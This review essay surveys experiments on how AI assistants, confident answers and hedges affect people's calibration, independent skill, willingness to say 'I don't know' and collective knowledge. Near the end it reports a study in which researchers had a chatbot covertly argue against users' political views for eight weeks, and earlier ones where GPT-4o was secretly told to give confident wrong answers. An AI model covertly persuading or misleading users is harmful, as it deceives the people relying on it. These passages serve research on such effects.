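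It is less clear whether the trainees learned anything about their own uncertainty. He et al. measured calibration as the gap between a person's average confidence and their accuracy. In the first study, the workshop group's accuracy rose by 3.2 points and its gap shrank by 3.4. If the trainees were overconfident, as novices usually are, the whole improvement in calibration could have come from learning more about scans, with no change in their confidence.

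The reduced version is the closest match to the white-blood-cell experiment, because it gave trainees a probability without the measurements. It made them about 5 points more accurate but no better calibrated. Several differences between the experiments might explain this. The trainees saw ten cases in a video, whereas the novices judged a hundred cells and saw a number after each judgement. The outline also showed the trainees where to look, which would help them recognize cancer but not judge their own confidence. He and colleagues report how accurate their AI was but not whether its probabilities were cautious, so the trainees may never have seen the caution they needed to learn.

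### Shared errors

The AI's help in the workshop benefited groups of trainees less than individuals. When three people vote on a scan, the majority can correct one person's mistake only if the other two don't make the same one. To measure the effect of shared mistakes, He and colleagues calculated how accurate such votes would be and compared this with the accuracy expected if the trainees' errors were independent. In the first study, votes fell short of the expected accuracy by 5.1 points among trainees who never had the AI, 6.4 among those who had it in the workshop, and 2.3 among those who had it during the scans.

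For each scan a trainee got wrong, the researchers also counted how many of the other 83 people in her group got it wrong too. The average was 47 without the AI, 41 with its help in the workshop and 26 with its help during the scans.

Part of this decline occurred simply because people with help made fewer mistakes. If each group's mistakes had been spread evenly over the scans, the three averages would have been about 27, 24 and 20. Without the AI, errors were about 1.8 times as concentrated as they would be by chance, compared with 1.7 times with workshop help and 1.3 times with help during the scans. Workshop help therefore hardly changed how much people's errors overlapped.

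He and colleagues think that everyone in the workshop learned similar rules from the same ten annotated cases, whereas those who had the AI during the scans could compare each prediction with their own reading. But in the first study, the group with the AI still had it when the researchers counted the errors. The second study removes that problem, and its results are less clear. Trainees who had lost the AI after 15 scans shared fewer errors than those who never had it (an average of 18 people against 32), but they also made far fewer errors overall. Relative to chance, their errors were about as concentrated as the other group's. Their votes did come closer to the independent standard, falling 2.6 points short instead of 5.2.

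The second study also compares the two kinds of help less directly. The workshop group saw less information, covering fewer cases, and did not read the scans themselves. Any of these differences could have affected how similar their errors were, so the timing of the help may not be the cause.

### From images to conversation

Hegeman and colleagues tested people in the same session, minutes after they last saw the AI. The study by He and colleagues also covered only a short period. Neither team can say whether the improvements would last a week, and the general caution people took from the cautious probabilities could fade as quickly as it appeared.

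Both teams also used images of one kind, with a single yes-or-no question and a number beside each image. A user of a general assistant might ask about a tax rule, a rash and a train strike in the same morning, and get a "probably" for one and a plain answer for the others. She would see far fewer comparable examples, and the wording might be a poor guide to how likely each answer is to be right. A general level of caution may carry over from one subject to another more easily than knowledge of particular cells, but neither team tested people on a second subject. If caution does carry over, it could also make people less sure of things they know well, as the online course did with the Canadian analysts.

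The novices also made their own estimates, a hundred times in a row, and could compare each one with the AI's. Most assistants don't ask users for an estimate.

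## Whether users stop forming judgements of their own

Most assistants answer without asking what users think, so users can adopt an answer before they have a view of their own. One fear is that they will stop saying "I don't know". Another is that, after relying on the assistant often enough, they will lose the ability to work things out alone or stop trying. Experiments strongly support the first fear, but only for assistants that do not hedge. The evidence for the second is weaker and depends on what people ask the assistant to do.

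### Giving up "I don't know"

Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 people for *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the model was nearly always wrong. From the second experiment onwards, participants saw answers the model had given in the first.

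| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| Second | No | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
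| Fifth (advice shown automatically) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth (advice shown automatically) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without payment, average confidence was 30 for people working alone and 76 for people with the AI, who got far fewer answers right. The AI must therefore have led some people away from answers they would have got right on their own.

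Payment helped a little. When the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question, those with the AI asked for its advice less often and withheld 8% of answers instead of 2%, but they still answered far too often. In the fourth experiment, people working alone got about 45% of the questions they answered right, close to the 50% needed to break even. People with the AI got 17% right, which cost them about 6 cents a question.

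The experiments did not test hedged advice. All 18 of the model's recorded answers are flat assertions, such as "Monica drives a small, colorful vintage Fiat 600". The researchers also counted participants' hedged responses, such as "green?", as answers, so the experiments measured how often people declined to answer but not other ways they might express doubt.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people could not have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong, but participants had no easy way to know that. In the third experiment, people who had the AI and were paid for accuracy were about 74% confident on average. At that confidence, they could expect to earn about 5 cents a question by answering, so answering was reasonable given their mistaken trust in the model. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether people withhold an answer as rarely when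 the advice is usually right.

The researchers also did not take the AI away and ask more questions. The results therefore show what people do with an answer in front of them, but not whether they would be slower to admit ignorance the next day without the AI.

### Following wrong answers to puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, where a person deliberately hands over part of a task, as with a calculator. Their three experiments used seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others, always confidently and with a brief explanation.

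In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the AI solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles, and then followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Their overall confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people without it, and it did not fall significantly when they happened to get more puzzles with wrong advice.

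The 80% probably overstates how often people gave up thinking. The AI's wrong answer was the one people tend to reach on their own, and people without the AI got more than half the puzzles wrong. Some of those who "surrendered" had presumably already reached the same answer. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 32% is better evidence of harm.

In the third experiment, some participants earned money for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% for people who received neither money nor feedback, and accepted slightly more of its right ones, so they were more selective, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Motivated participants could also check the AI's answers by working through the puzzles themselves, whereas people can't work out the colour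 of a turtle in a film they haven't seen.

Shaw and Nave suggest that confidence scores or other signs of uncertainty might encourage people to think, but they did not test any. Each participant used the AI in a single session.

### Missing practice

Even an assistant that is always right can deprive a user of practice. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, with 1,222 people. In the first, some participants worked on 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. There was no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers treated skipping a problem as a sign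 of giving up.

People who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three practice problems. That removed 26% of the people working alone but only 3% of the AI group, whose weaker members could get their answers from GPT-5.

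The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before introducing the AI. Among the 585 people in the analysis, the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% for the AI group against 77% for the other group). The AI group also skipped slightly more problems (10% against 7%), but that difference could be due to chance. At the end, people in the AI group reported how they had used the AI.

| Main use of the AI | Share of AI group | Solved afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
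|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Hints or clarifications | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| None | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| No AI available | | 77% | 7% |

The losses were concentrated among people who asked the AI for answers. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted answers may have cared less about the task from the start. They scored similarly to everyone else on the first test, though it had only three easy problems and could have missed a difference.

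People said "I don't know" less often when they had the film advice. Skipping a fraction problem is a similar response, but Liu and colleagues' participants did it more often after losing the AI. Neither change shows better judgement. Many of those who skipped a problem could probably have solved it with more effort. Someone who says "I don't know" more often after a year with an assistant may have become more honest about her limits, or may just give up sooner.

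Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, measured how long people thought before they asked for help. Their 124 participants worked out the order of six objects from five clues, first alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some could get help, then alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and cost a fraction of a point. The researchers estimated each person's gain in ability from the first stage to the last as

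$$\text{expected gain} = 0.668 - 0.531\,\theta + 0.125\,s$$

where *θ* is the person's initial ability and *s* is the share of time in the middle stage that she spent working before her first request on each puzzle, both relative to the average. People who thought for longer before asking gained more, though the estimate is imprecise (95% interval for the last coefficient 0.002 to 0.246). When the researchers used the number of requests instead, they found no relationship. Someone who struggled for three minutes and then asked for two positions apparently lost less than someone who asked for one immediately.

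Participants chose how long to think, so this is only a correlation, but the researchers assigned the price of help at random. In the final stage, people who had been offered cheap help were as accurate as those offered none, but took about 112 seconds per puzzle instead of 92. This is better evidence that cheap help slowed learning, although the slower group could have caught up with a little more practice.

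Handing over a judgement can also change how well people judge their own accuracy. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) had people make diagnostic decisions with different amounts of support. Those without support were the best calibrated. People who handed over only the judgement were overconfident, while those who handed over both memory and judgement were underconfident.

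### Doctors after three months with an AI

The experiments on practice lasted an hour or less. Field evidence covering months comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI once they were using it regularly. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI on 1,443 patients, some in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the others in the three months after.

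Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier patients and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Marcin Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and speculated that overreliance on the AI was partly responsible.

The study can't confirm that because it compared different patients at different times and had no centres that went without AI. A change in workload, staff or patients could have contributed. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, advises against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. A study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues had contrasting results, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls "a reassuring signal".

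The Polish result is a good reason to test whether people in other jobs lose skill too. It is weaker evidence about conversational assistants, because spotting a growth on video is a different skill from deciding whether to believe a written answer.

### When deferring makes sense

A user who defers to a better source may be judging well. If she is right about 60% of tax questions and an assistant is right about 95%, she will make fewer mistakes by taking its answers. Shaw and Nave accept this and write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

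People can also defer too little. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes an experiment in which fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than the AI alone. They could have matched it by following its estimate, so they must have given that estimate too little weight.

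This reply is convincing when the only aim is to get the answer right, but it doesn't address lost practice. The help with Wu and colleagues' puzzles was always correct, and GPT-5 had the solutions to the fraction problems in Liu and colleagues' study, so bad advice can't explain why people did worse later. Deferring well also takes some knowledge. For example, a user who can no longer do a rough tax calculation has lost one way of noticing that an answer is off by a factor of ten.

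If users stop forming their own judgements, whether that matters depends on the skill. Few people regret being unable to take square roots by hand, and someone who asks about a rash once in five years has no skill to lose. The case for practice is stronger when users often have to decide alone or are supposed to catch the assistant's mistakes.

### Hints, answers and reminders

An assistant can help without doing all the thinking. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students GPT-4 for mathematics practice. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), students with the unrestricted version did better in practice than students who had never had AI, but worse in a later exam taken without it, and they did not notice the decline. A version that gave hints but withheld full solutions prevented the decline, although it did not raise exam results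 above those of students without AI.

Maier and colleagues cite evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and that some people get round the restriction. They therefore left the answers available and tried to change how people used them. In a preregistered experiment, 704 British adults practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. The assistant offered guidance by default but gave a full answer if someone explicitly asked.

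After each practice problem, some participants received metacognitive feedback, which was meant to help them monitor their own thinking. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding. A second group earned more points for a right answer if they had asked for less help, and a third group had both the feedback and the points scheme.

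| Practice condition | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Right on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for effort | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer and raised the odds of getting a test question right by about 50%. Both effects passed the researchers' planned one-sided tests, but the 95% interval for the test scores runs from a 2% reduction in the odds to a 133% increase, so the benefit could be tiny. The points made people use the assistant less but did not improve their scores.

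The feedback seems to have worked by making people less likely to ask for full answers on consecutive problems. After asking for one full answer, people without feedback asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback. About as many people in the feedback group as in the AI-only group asked for at least one full answer.

The AI alone did no significant harm in this experiment, possibly because people had to ask for a full answer. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever did, whereas 61% of Liu and colleagues' AI users said they had used the AI mainly for answers. However, the estimate of the AI's effect is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable loss.

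Participants who had received the feedback did more of the work themselves, but they were no better at judging how well they had done it. All participants predicted their test scores and rated their confidence in each answer. Those who had received feedback were no better than the others at predicting their scores or at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

### What a hedge could change

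None of these experiments compared hedged answers with plain ones, so the evidence for hedges is indirect. A user who reads "I'm not sure, but I think it's a Fiat" might stop and think about the film. She might also accept the assistant's doubt as uncritically as she would have accepted its answer.

The hedged answers a user rejects can help show whether she is still forming her own judgements. If she thinks about each answer, she should reject mainly the wrong ones, at least when she knows enough to tell, whereas a user who simply adopts the assistant's doubt will reject right and wrong answers alike.

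Some evidence suggests that hedges prompt people to do more work. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges modestly increased searching. Shaw and Nave's third experiment also shows that people can selectively resist wrong answers when they have a reason to. But the participants in that experiment had money at stake and saw their mistakes, whereas a hedge provides no financial incentive or feedback.

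The evidence that users adopt an assistant's doubt is somewhat stronger. Fregosi and colleagues used logic puzzles that people can work out for themselves, yet low confidence from a miscalibrated AI still led participants to reject correct recommendations. When Poelitz and colleagues based hedges on a model's own uncertainty, people became at least as reluctant to accept its right moves as its wrong ones. The novices who saw cautious probabilities for white blood cells became more cautious in general without learning which cells were hard.

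A user who copies an assistant's well-calibrated "probably" will make better decisions than one who treats every answer as certain. But she gets no more practice at judging uncertainty than the other user, and if the hedge is wrong, she has no estimate of her own to compare it with.

A hedge might also do little to get people to answer "I don't know" again. Under the payment rule in the film experiments, a person does better to abstain only when her confidence is below 50%. A hedge would have to lower the confidence of someone at the average, 74%, by more than 24 points. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges on half of the answers reduced overall agreement with the AI by only about 6 points. Agreement isn't the same as confidence, and some people would start closer to the threshold, but a mild hedge probably wouldn't lead most people to abstain.

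A hedged answer also lets the user reply "probably a Fiat" instead of "I don't know", and Marcoccia and colleagues' rule would still count her hedged reply as an answer. If the assistant declined to name a car, she would be in much the same position as the people without AI, who withheld between a sixth and almost half of their answers. Refusing might therefore protect the habit better than hedging, but the user would also lose the assistant's right answers.

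### Asking for the user's estimate first

A hedge is more useful to someone who already has an opinion. Suppose a user thinks there is a 60% chance her train will run on Friday, and the assistant says it will "probably" be cancelled. She can weigh the two views and has a reason to ask why they differ. If she had made no estimate of her own, she would have only the assistant's hedged answer.

Several findings favour asking the user for her own judgement before the assistant gives its answer. Wu and colleagues recommend interfaces that encourage an initial attempt. They cite a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, in which designs that made people think before accepting advice reduced overreliance on an AI. *Harder Than You Think* reports eight experiments with 2,440 people on various kinds of outside help. People judged their own ability more accurately when the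 help was delayed or when they had to choose it, perhaps because they had a chance to see what they could do alone.

Requiring people to ask for advice does not preserve every habit of independent judgement. Participants in the film study said "I don't know" almost as rarely when they had to request the advice as when it appeared automatically.

The income-prediction experiments by Cau and Spano and by Li and colleagues showed that people who make their own estimate first can still follow the AI afterwards. The novices in the white-blood-cell experiment all made an estimate first, so we can't tell how much doing so contributed to the better calibration of those who saw the cautious display.

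Giving an estimate for every question would also be tedious, and a user with no idea what is causing her rash would have to make one up. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect something similar happened in their third experiment, where people working alone had to rate their confidence in every answer. They said "I don't know" only 17% of the time, about half as often as in the other experiments without payment. An assistant that asks for a number first could therefore encourage guessing, unless it also accepts "I don't know".

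## Effects when many people depend on the same assistants

Someone who knows better can often correct a mistaken doubt that a user picks up from her assistant. That becomes harder when her friends, her doctor and the journalists she reads have asked the same assistant and received the same hedge. Small effects on individuals may therefore matter more when millions of people share them, and a group can suffer some of the harm even while each member benefits.

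### Relying on a source one cannot check

Depending on other people for knowledge is not a fault in itself. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that a layperson is justified in believing a claim, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, if she has good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for it, even if she could never follow those reasons. Hardwig concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself", because someone who tried to work everything out for herself would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

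Hardwig points out that a layperson who defers to an expert adds nothing to the evidence for a claim, and that a chain of people relying on each other has to end with someone who has done the inquiry. If a million people believe something about a tax rule because an assistant told them so, their agreement is no evidence that it is right.

Hardwig also doubts that laypeople can do much to test an expert directly. A few questions may expose an obvious quack, but otherwise a patient has to ask other doctors whether her cardiologist is any good. This works if the other doctors judge for themselves, but not if they all put her question to the assistant that recommended the cardiologist and repeat its opinion to her.

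Hardwig's argument about human experts also suggests what any source should provide to people who can't check its answers. A layperson's trust is reasonable only if she has reason to think good evidence supports the answer. If a source expresses the same confidence with or without such evidence, she loses that reason. Truthful hedges therefore help make it reasonable to defer, and users need them most on unfamiliar subjects.

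Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, worries that too few people will still understand the reasons for what everyone believes. Hila argues that language models reliably pass on information that people have already justified, but don't understand the justification. The more reliable the models are, the less reason users have to understand the answers themselves, and users may become worse at their jobs and at their duties as citizens. Hila's argument is philosophical and includes no measurements.

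Hila and Hardwig disagree less than they seem to. Most people can safely defer on most subjects if enough people in each field can still tell when the assistant is wrong. But those people use assistants too. If AI caused the fall in the Polish doctors' detection of growths, that is troubling because patients rely on doctors to notice what the AI misses.

### How many judgements a crowd contains

The average of many people's estimates is usually better than a typical person's estimate, because people err in different directions and their errors partly cancel. Errors that everyone shares don't cancel. If *N* people are equally accurate and *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors, their average is only as good as the average of

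$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,r}$$

people who err independently. Survey statisticians use the same formula to allow for the similar answers they get from members of one household.

| Correlation between errors | What 100 people are worth | What a million people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

As a crowd grows, the number of independent judgments it is equivalent to approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between people's errors. At a correlation of 0.2 that limit is five, so asking more than a few dozen people adds little.

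A shared assistant can produce a correlation of 0.2 between people's errors even if they follow it only in part. Suppose that people and the assistant are equally accurate, that all their errors are independent and have a variance of 1, and that everyone moves a third of the way from her own estimate to the assistant's. The assistant's error then contributes (1/3)² = 0.11 to the variance of each final estimate, and the person's own error contributes (2/3)² = 0.44, for a total of 0.56, down from 1. Because the assistant's error is the same for everyone, the correlation is 0.11/0.56 = 0.2. Although each estimate is more accurate, the average of 100 of them has a variance of 0.12, more than eleven times the 0.01 it would have if nobody had consulted the assistant.

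The example leaves out two points in the assistant's favour. People who read the same newspapers and went to the same schools already make many of the same mistakes, as the trainees reading lung scans did without any AI. The assistant may also be much more accurate than a person. If its error variance were less than a twentieth of a person's, it would improve even the average of the 100. The loss arises only where people pool their judgements, as they do on juries, in committees and in forecasting teams, and not when a woman asks about her own rash.

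Using one assistant for every subject may add to the problem. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically how AI systems that pool information affect what a society learns. Specialized systems trained on local or topic-specific data improve learning in every setting the paper considers. Replacing them with a single global system worsens learning about at least one of the things people want to know.

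### When everyone hears the same hedge

Hedges can make people's errors less alike, which may help a group even if each member becomes slightly less accurate. If a hedge leads everyone in the example to move only a tenth of the way towards the assistant's estimate, the correlation between their errors falls to about 0.01, and 100 people are worth about 45 independent ones. The variance of each person's error is then 0.82 instead of 0.56, but the variance of the group's average falls from 0.12 to 0.02.

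But users of the same assistant see the same hedges, so those who rely on them to decide what to check will all overlook the same mistakes. The hypothetical assistant that hedged sparingly gave ten wrong answers in a hundred and hedged eight of them. If its users check only the hedged answers, none of them will catch the other two errors, however many users there are. Suppose instead that each of 100 users also checks one unhedged answer in twenty, chosen at random. The chance that nobody checks a particular unhedged error is then 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. One user's check is enough for everyone if it finds the error and that user tells the others.

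A society benefits when some people check answers that sound certain. But checking would take each of them more time than it saved, so few people have a personal reason to do it.

Mistaken doubt also spreads this way. The same assistant hedged twelve right answers in every hundred, and all its users would come to doubt those twelve. If one of them is that a vaccine is safe, the doubt could reduce vaccination across a country, even though it does little damage in a single user.

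Some evidence suggests that an AI can lower people's confidence for weeks. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, people discussed issues such as housing and immigration with an AI that tried to either weaken or strengthen their views. The conversations reduced confidence in those views, with effects lasting up to 21 days, but there was no sign that they could increase it. An ordinary "I'm not certain" would presumably have a smaller effect than a deliberate attempt to change someone's mind. It is also impossible to tell whether these people became better calibrated, because a view on immigration policy has no right answer to score it against.

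### A model of knowledge collapse

Individuals have no private reason to check on everyone else's behalf, which is an example of a more general problem that economists have tried to model. The term "knowledge collapse" is common in this work but has more than one meaning. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes Peterson's definition, a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people, and links it to the growing role of a few language models in distributing knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use the term for something more drastic, the eventual disappearance of a community's general knowledge.

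In one model, a person needs two kinds of knowledge to do a task well. A doctor needs general knowledge of how diseases work and specific knowledge of what is wrong with her patient. The specific knowledge is useless without the general knowledge. When she works hard on a case, she learns about that patient and also adds a little to what her whole community knows. Nobody rewards her for that addition, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work. If an AI starts giving her good advice about individual patients, she works less, which is sensible for her, but the community learns less from her.

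General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If *X<sub>t</sub>* is the precision of the community's general knowledge in period *t*, then

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda\, I\, e_t} + \Sigma^2$$

Here *e<sub>t</sub>* is each person's effort, *I* is the number of people who pool what they learn, *λ* is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces, and *Σ*² is how fast the world changes. Suppose that *X* is 4, *Σ*² is 0.05 and the community's effort adds 1. Then 1/(4 + 1) + 0.05 = 0.25, and *X* stays at 1/0.25 = 4. If an AI halves the effort, the sum becomes 1/(4 + 0.5) + 0.05 ≈ 0.27, and *X* falls to about 3.7. With effort fixed at that lower level, *X* would eventually settle at about 2.9. In the model it falls further, because effort is less worthwhile when people have less general knowledge, so they try less and learn even less.

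Whether the decline stops depends on how strongly people react to the rewards for effort. Acemoglu and colleagues set the cost of effort at *e<sup>α</sup>*/*α*, which gives an elasticity of 1/(*α* − 1). If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge settles at a lower level but survives. Above 4 there is a tipping point, and a community that starts with too little knowledge loses all of it. If the AI's accuracy also passes a certain threshold, every community with an elasticity above 4 loses all its general knowledge, however much it had at first. An elasticity of 4 is a very strong reaction, since it means a 10% fall in the reward for extra effort reduces effort by about a third.

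More accurate AI advice can thus help people up to a point and harm them beyond it, while better pooling of what people learn always helps in the model. A policy brief from the MIT Stone Center recommends that governments first impose a moratorium on "agentic" AI, the kind that gives such tailored advice, and then permanently cap its accuracy.

Honest hedging would not prevent the collapse. People in the model already know how accurate the AI is and weigh its advice correctly. They stop learning because the advice is good, so correcting their trust would change nothing. Hedges could help only by getting people to do work they would otherwise skip, and in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, hedges did little to increase that work.

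Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that the argument depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured. It probably differs between occupations, since licences, liability and reputation push doctors and lawyers to keep up their own knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi also reject the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, citing AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. An assistant might also increase the public value of human effort, for example by helping a doctor write up an unusual case. And people have expected new technologies to ruin the mind since Plato's Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful.

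The point about AlphaFold is the most damaging, because AI will presumably do more research as it improves. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate it. When they let AI generate general knowledge without human help, some knowledge survives the collapse, and their other conclusions hold as long as AI is not a perfect substitute for human effort. They don't address Robbins's complaint, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, that each generation in the model is made up of identical people and never overlaps with the next. Robbins argues that including the overlap between real generations would change the model's main results about stability.

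The best evidence that people are contributing less comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues in which activity fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites. This decline makes the next person with the same bug less likely to find another programmer's solution. It doesn't show that programmers put in less effort, since they may have been doing just as much thinking in private chats.

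Other models also allow for losses. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes one by Collins and colleagues in which an AI becomes less useful as more people rely on it, and society can end up worse off than before it had AI. These models show that such an outcome is possible under their assumptions, but they can't show whether it has begun.

### Feedback between people and AI

People's habits also influence AI, because developers train models on human judgements and writing. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tracked a small bias from people to AI and back in experiments with 1,401 people.

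In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it labeled 65% of groups "sad". New participants then judged 300 groups and saw the classifier's answer after giving each of their own. Before seeing any of its answers, they had chosen "sad" 49.9% of the time. Once they began seeing them, "sad" made up an average of 56.3% of their first answers, reaching 61% in the last block. When people replaced the classifier, the bias did not grow.

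Participants gave those first answers before seeing the AI's verdict on the same faces, so they were not copying it. They had learned a general lean from its earlier verdicts, much as the novices in the white-blood-cell experiment learned general caution. But those 300 judgements came from a single experiment in which the AI was present throughout, so the figures don't show how long the lean would last without it.

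The classifier exaggerated the bias because its training answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on accurate answers with a 3-point bias, it reproduced the 3 points, but when they used random answers with the same bias, it called every group sad. This makes sense for a system that has to choose one answer, because if 53% of the training answers are "sad" and nothing in the pictures helps predict which ones, "sad" is always the best guess.

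A well-calibrated classifier would have given a probability of 53% each time, which would have shown users how uncertain each verdict was. Hedging might therefore weaken this kind of loop, although Glickman and Sharot showed participants only verdicts in this experiment. Hedging could also create its own loop. If people slightly over-hedge a subject and a model learns to hedge it every time, users may come to see the subject as more doubtful than anyone did at the start. People can also learn better judgement this way, as Glickman and Sharot found when participants used an accurate AI.

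One sign of such a loop would be people using assistants' phrases in their own speech and writing. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which essays written with ChatGPT were much more alike than essays written without it. That effect was on writing done with the tool, and nobody seems to have measured whether hedges such as "I'm not certain, but" are becoming more common in people's unaided speech. Counting hedges in published text would not answer this, because an assistant may have written the text. Even a clear rise in speech might reflect a change in manners rather than in how sure people feel.

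### What large studies have measured

AI companies' records of millions of conversations show little about users' habits. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, explains that these logs record the task, the style of interaction and the result, but never what the user could have done alone. Controlled experiments do measure unaided ability, but the ones Fan reviews have at most about a thousand participants each and give mixed results. In one with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unaided scores, and most of the gain remained after a week. In another with 120 people, those who had used a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Fan concludes that nobody can yet make a claim about the whole population in either direction.

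Fan found two exceptions, both on platforms with built-in tests or ratings. On one, a learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve after ChatGPT came out. Their scores fell on supervised tests of what they remembered but rose on unsupervised tests. The natural explanation is that they used AI on the unsupervised tests and learned less, but the data are observational, and other things about students may have changed over the same period.

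There is also little research on longer-term harm. In *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) found 584 empirical papers, only 21 of them about AI. Those 21 relied mostly on people's own reports. The review deliberately collected evidence of harm, so it can't show how often AI use causes no harm.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a rare experiment lasting months, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had people use it for four weeks, and average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. They then randomly divided 3,160 users into groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's opinion of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups had an ordinary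 chatbot, and some of those users had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 | 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. Still, the covert effect was tiny. The chatbot mentioned a basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw a mention. Even so, they rated it as more biased than users of the ordinary chatbot rated theirs, and were less willing to keep using it.

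A hedging assistant would not face the same obstacle, since it can hedge on any subject. Its users would meet hedges far more often, which is a reason to expect a larger effect. Other results from the experiment are evidence against this. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion received more than twice as many persuasive messages as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys showed no sign of an effect building up over time. Brief remarks in conversations about something else may have little lasting effect, and most hedges are brief remarks.

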